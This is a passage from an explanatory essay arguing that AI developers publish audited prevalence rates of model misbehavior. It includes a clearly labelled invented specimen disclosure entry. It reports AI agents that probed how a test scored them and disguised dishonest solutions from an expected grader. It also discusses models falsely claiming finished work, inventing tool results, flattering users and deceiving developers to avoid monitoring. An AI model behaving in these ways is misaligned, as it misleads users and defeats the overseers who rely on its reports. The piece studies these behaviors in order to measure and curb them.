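A developer can also give its model the same request 1,000 times to learn whether a bad answer was a fluke, whereas Meta can't rerun a day on its platform to see whether the same people would post the same insults. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. The single most likely response from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, the model gave at least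 one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate the rate of such rare answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal workings to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 200 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as 1/200. Meta's stratified sampling works on the same principle.

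This works for one request at a time, and the researchers found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also found that estimates of a rare behavior, extreme use of computing resources, varied substantially with the mix of prompts. A developer therefore still needs a large sample of real prompts, and running 9,600 prompts 100 times each is not equivalent to taking 960,000 independent samples.

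Reruns also have to match real use. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 35.2, mostly because the simulated setup differed from the real one. Matching real use is harder for outside researchers, who normally test models through the programming interface rather than the ordinary chat interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to disordered and conspiratorial thinking in 56 long conversations and found that the same models behaved very differently in the two interfaces.

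The last advantage is that the developer built the system whose conduct it is measuring. Users write the violating posts on Facebook, and Meta's part is to find them and limit their spread. When a model lies about finishing a task, the developer can retrain it and improve every copy at once. Responsibility isn't always this clear, because a business that deploys the model may have given it bad instructions or too much access. Still, developers have more control over their models' conduct than Meta has over its users' posts, so it is fairer to hold them responsible for the prevalence rate.

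### Which kinds of misbehavior suit a rate

A rate works best for failures that are common enough to count, visible in the records and mostly unrelated to one another. OpenAI similarly considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks, and simulations of real use better for the range of problems likely to appear in ordinary traffic.

| Misbehavior | Best form of disclosure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
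| Claiming to have finished work that the system didn't do | Rate | Common, and logs can often settle it |
| Inventing the results of a search or calculation | Rate | Common, and the tool's records can settle it |
| Flattering users or confirming delusions | Rate, with the level of agreement between labelers | Common, but experts disagree about borderline cases |
| Making small changes the user didn't request | Rate by severity | Frequent and usually reversible |
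| Deleting data or using a password without permission | Rate, plus reports on serious cases | Countable, but one case can be very costly |
| Coordinated attacks, or deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring | Incident report | Rare, severe and likely to involve many agents |
| Making users dependent over several months | Surveys and long-term studies | No single conversation shows it |

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) compares rare failures of language models to aircraft accidents. Aviation authorities publish accident rates, but they also investigate individual crashes, because a low rate doesn't show why a plane crashed.

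The same is true of the Hugging Face attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them, which no rate could have revealed. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether a particular training run caused the behavior. METR's own investigation, which lasted six days on OpenAI's premises, fell short of this. It did not cover how training had produced the behavior or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information. METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report noted otherwise.

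Incident reports miss failures that nobody notices or reports, so a developer could also publish rates and state in each entry which incidents the rate leaves out.

### A specimen entry

The following entry is an illustration. The product and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The agent tells the user it has completed a step that its logs show it did not carry out. Work that it did badly doesn't count. |
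| System and period | Example Agent 3, January to March |
| Denominator | 400 million customer runs |
| Coverage | 70% of runs. Excludes customers whose data the company does not retain. |
| Sample | 100,000 runs, which an outside auditor drew at random from the covered runs |
| Labeling | Another developer's model flagged 600 runs. Two people read each of these and confirmed 240. |
| Rate | 0.24% of runs (95% range 0.21–0.27%), or about 670,000 covered runs |
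| Possible missed cases | The auditor read 5,000 unflagged runs and found none. Missed cases could add up to 0.06 percentage points. |
| By length of run | Under 10 minutes: 0.10%. From 10 to 60 minutes: 0.60%. Over an hour: 1.4%. |
| By severity | Minor: 216 cases. Moderate: 23. Serious: 1, with a separate incident report. |
| Worst week | 0.52%, after a faulty update in February |
| Previous version | 0.31% with the same definition and labelers, or 0.27% as originally published |
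| User survey | 3% of 5,000 users said they had noticed at least one false claim during the quarter |
| Later checks | The auditor will keep the sample for two years, with personal details removed |

The entry includes the previous version's rate under both definitions, so readers can see that the rate fell by 23%. Without the relabeled figure, the fall would appear to be only 11%. Readers can also see from the breakdown by length that someone who uses the agent for tasks of several hours should expect a false claim far more often than once in 400 runs.

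The entry's main weakness is its coverage, which leaves out 30% of runs. If the rate in those runs were 1%, the overall rate would be about 0.47%, nearly double the published one. The company could improve coverage by asking some of the excluded customers to let the auditor label a sample of runs on the customers' own computers.

Another objection is that a developer will train its model to score well once it has to publish the rate. It could train the agent on the grader's verdicts until the agent learned to say "the tests should pass now" instead of "I ran the tests". Users would get the same false impression, but the grader might no longer flag the answer. The developer could also lower the rate by counting each stage of a long task as a separate run.

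The agents in the Hugging Face attack show how this could happen even if a company doesn't intend it. They believed an automated grader would read their transcripts to see whether they had solved the task honestly, and they put a great deal of effort into making dishonest solutions look legitimate. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Models that learn what a grader rewards may therefore change how their behavior looks as well as how they behave.

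The objection is a good reason to protect the measurement, but not to keep the rate secret. Developers already train their models against internal tests, so a model can learn to satisfy a test without behaving better even if nothing is published. Developers should try to reduce false claims, and a falling rate is good news if the behavior itself has become rarer. To check whether it has, the auditor could use graders that the developer never trains against, change them from time to time, and have people read a fresh sample. If the developer's rate then fell by half while the auditor's rate and the user survey stayed the same, the model would probably have learned to satisfy the developer's grader.
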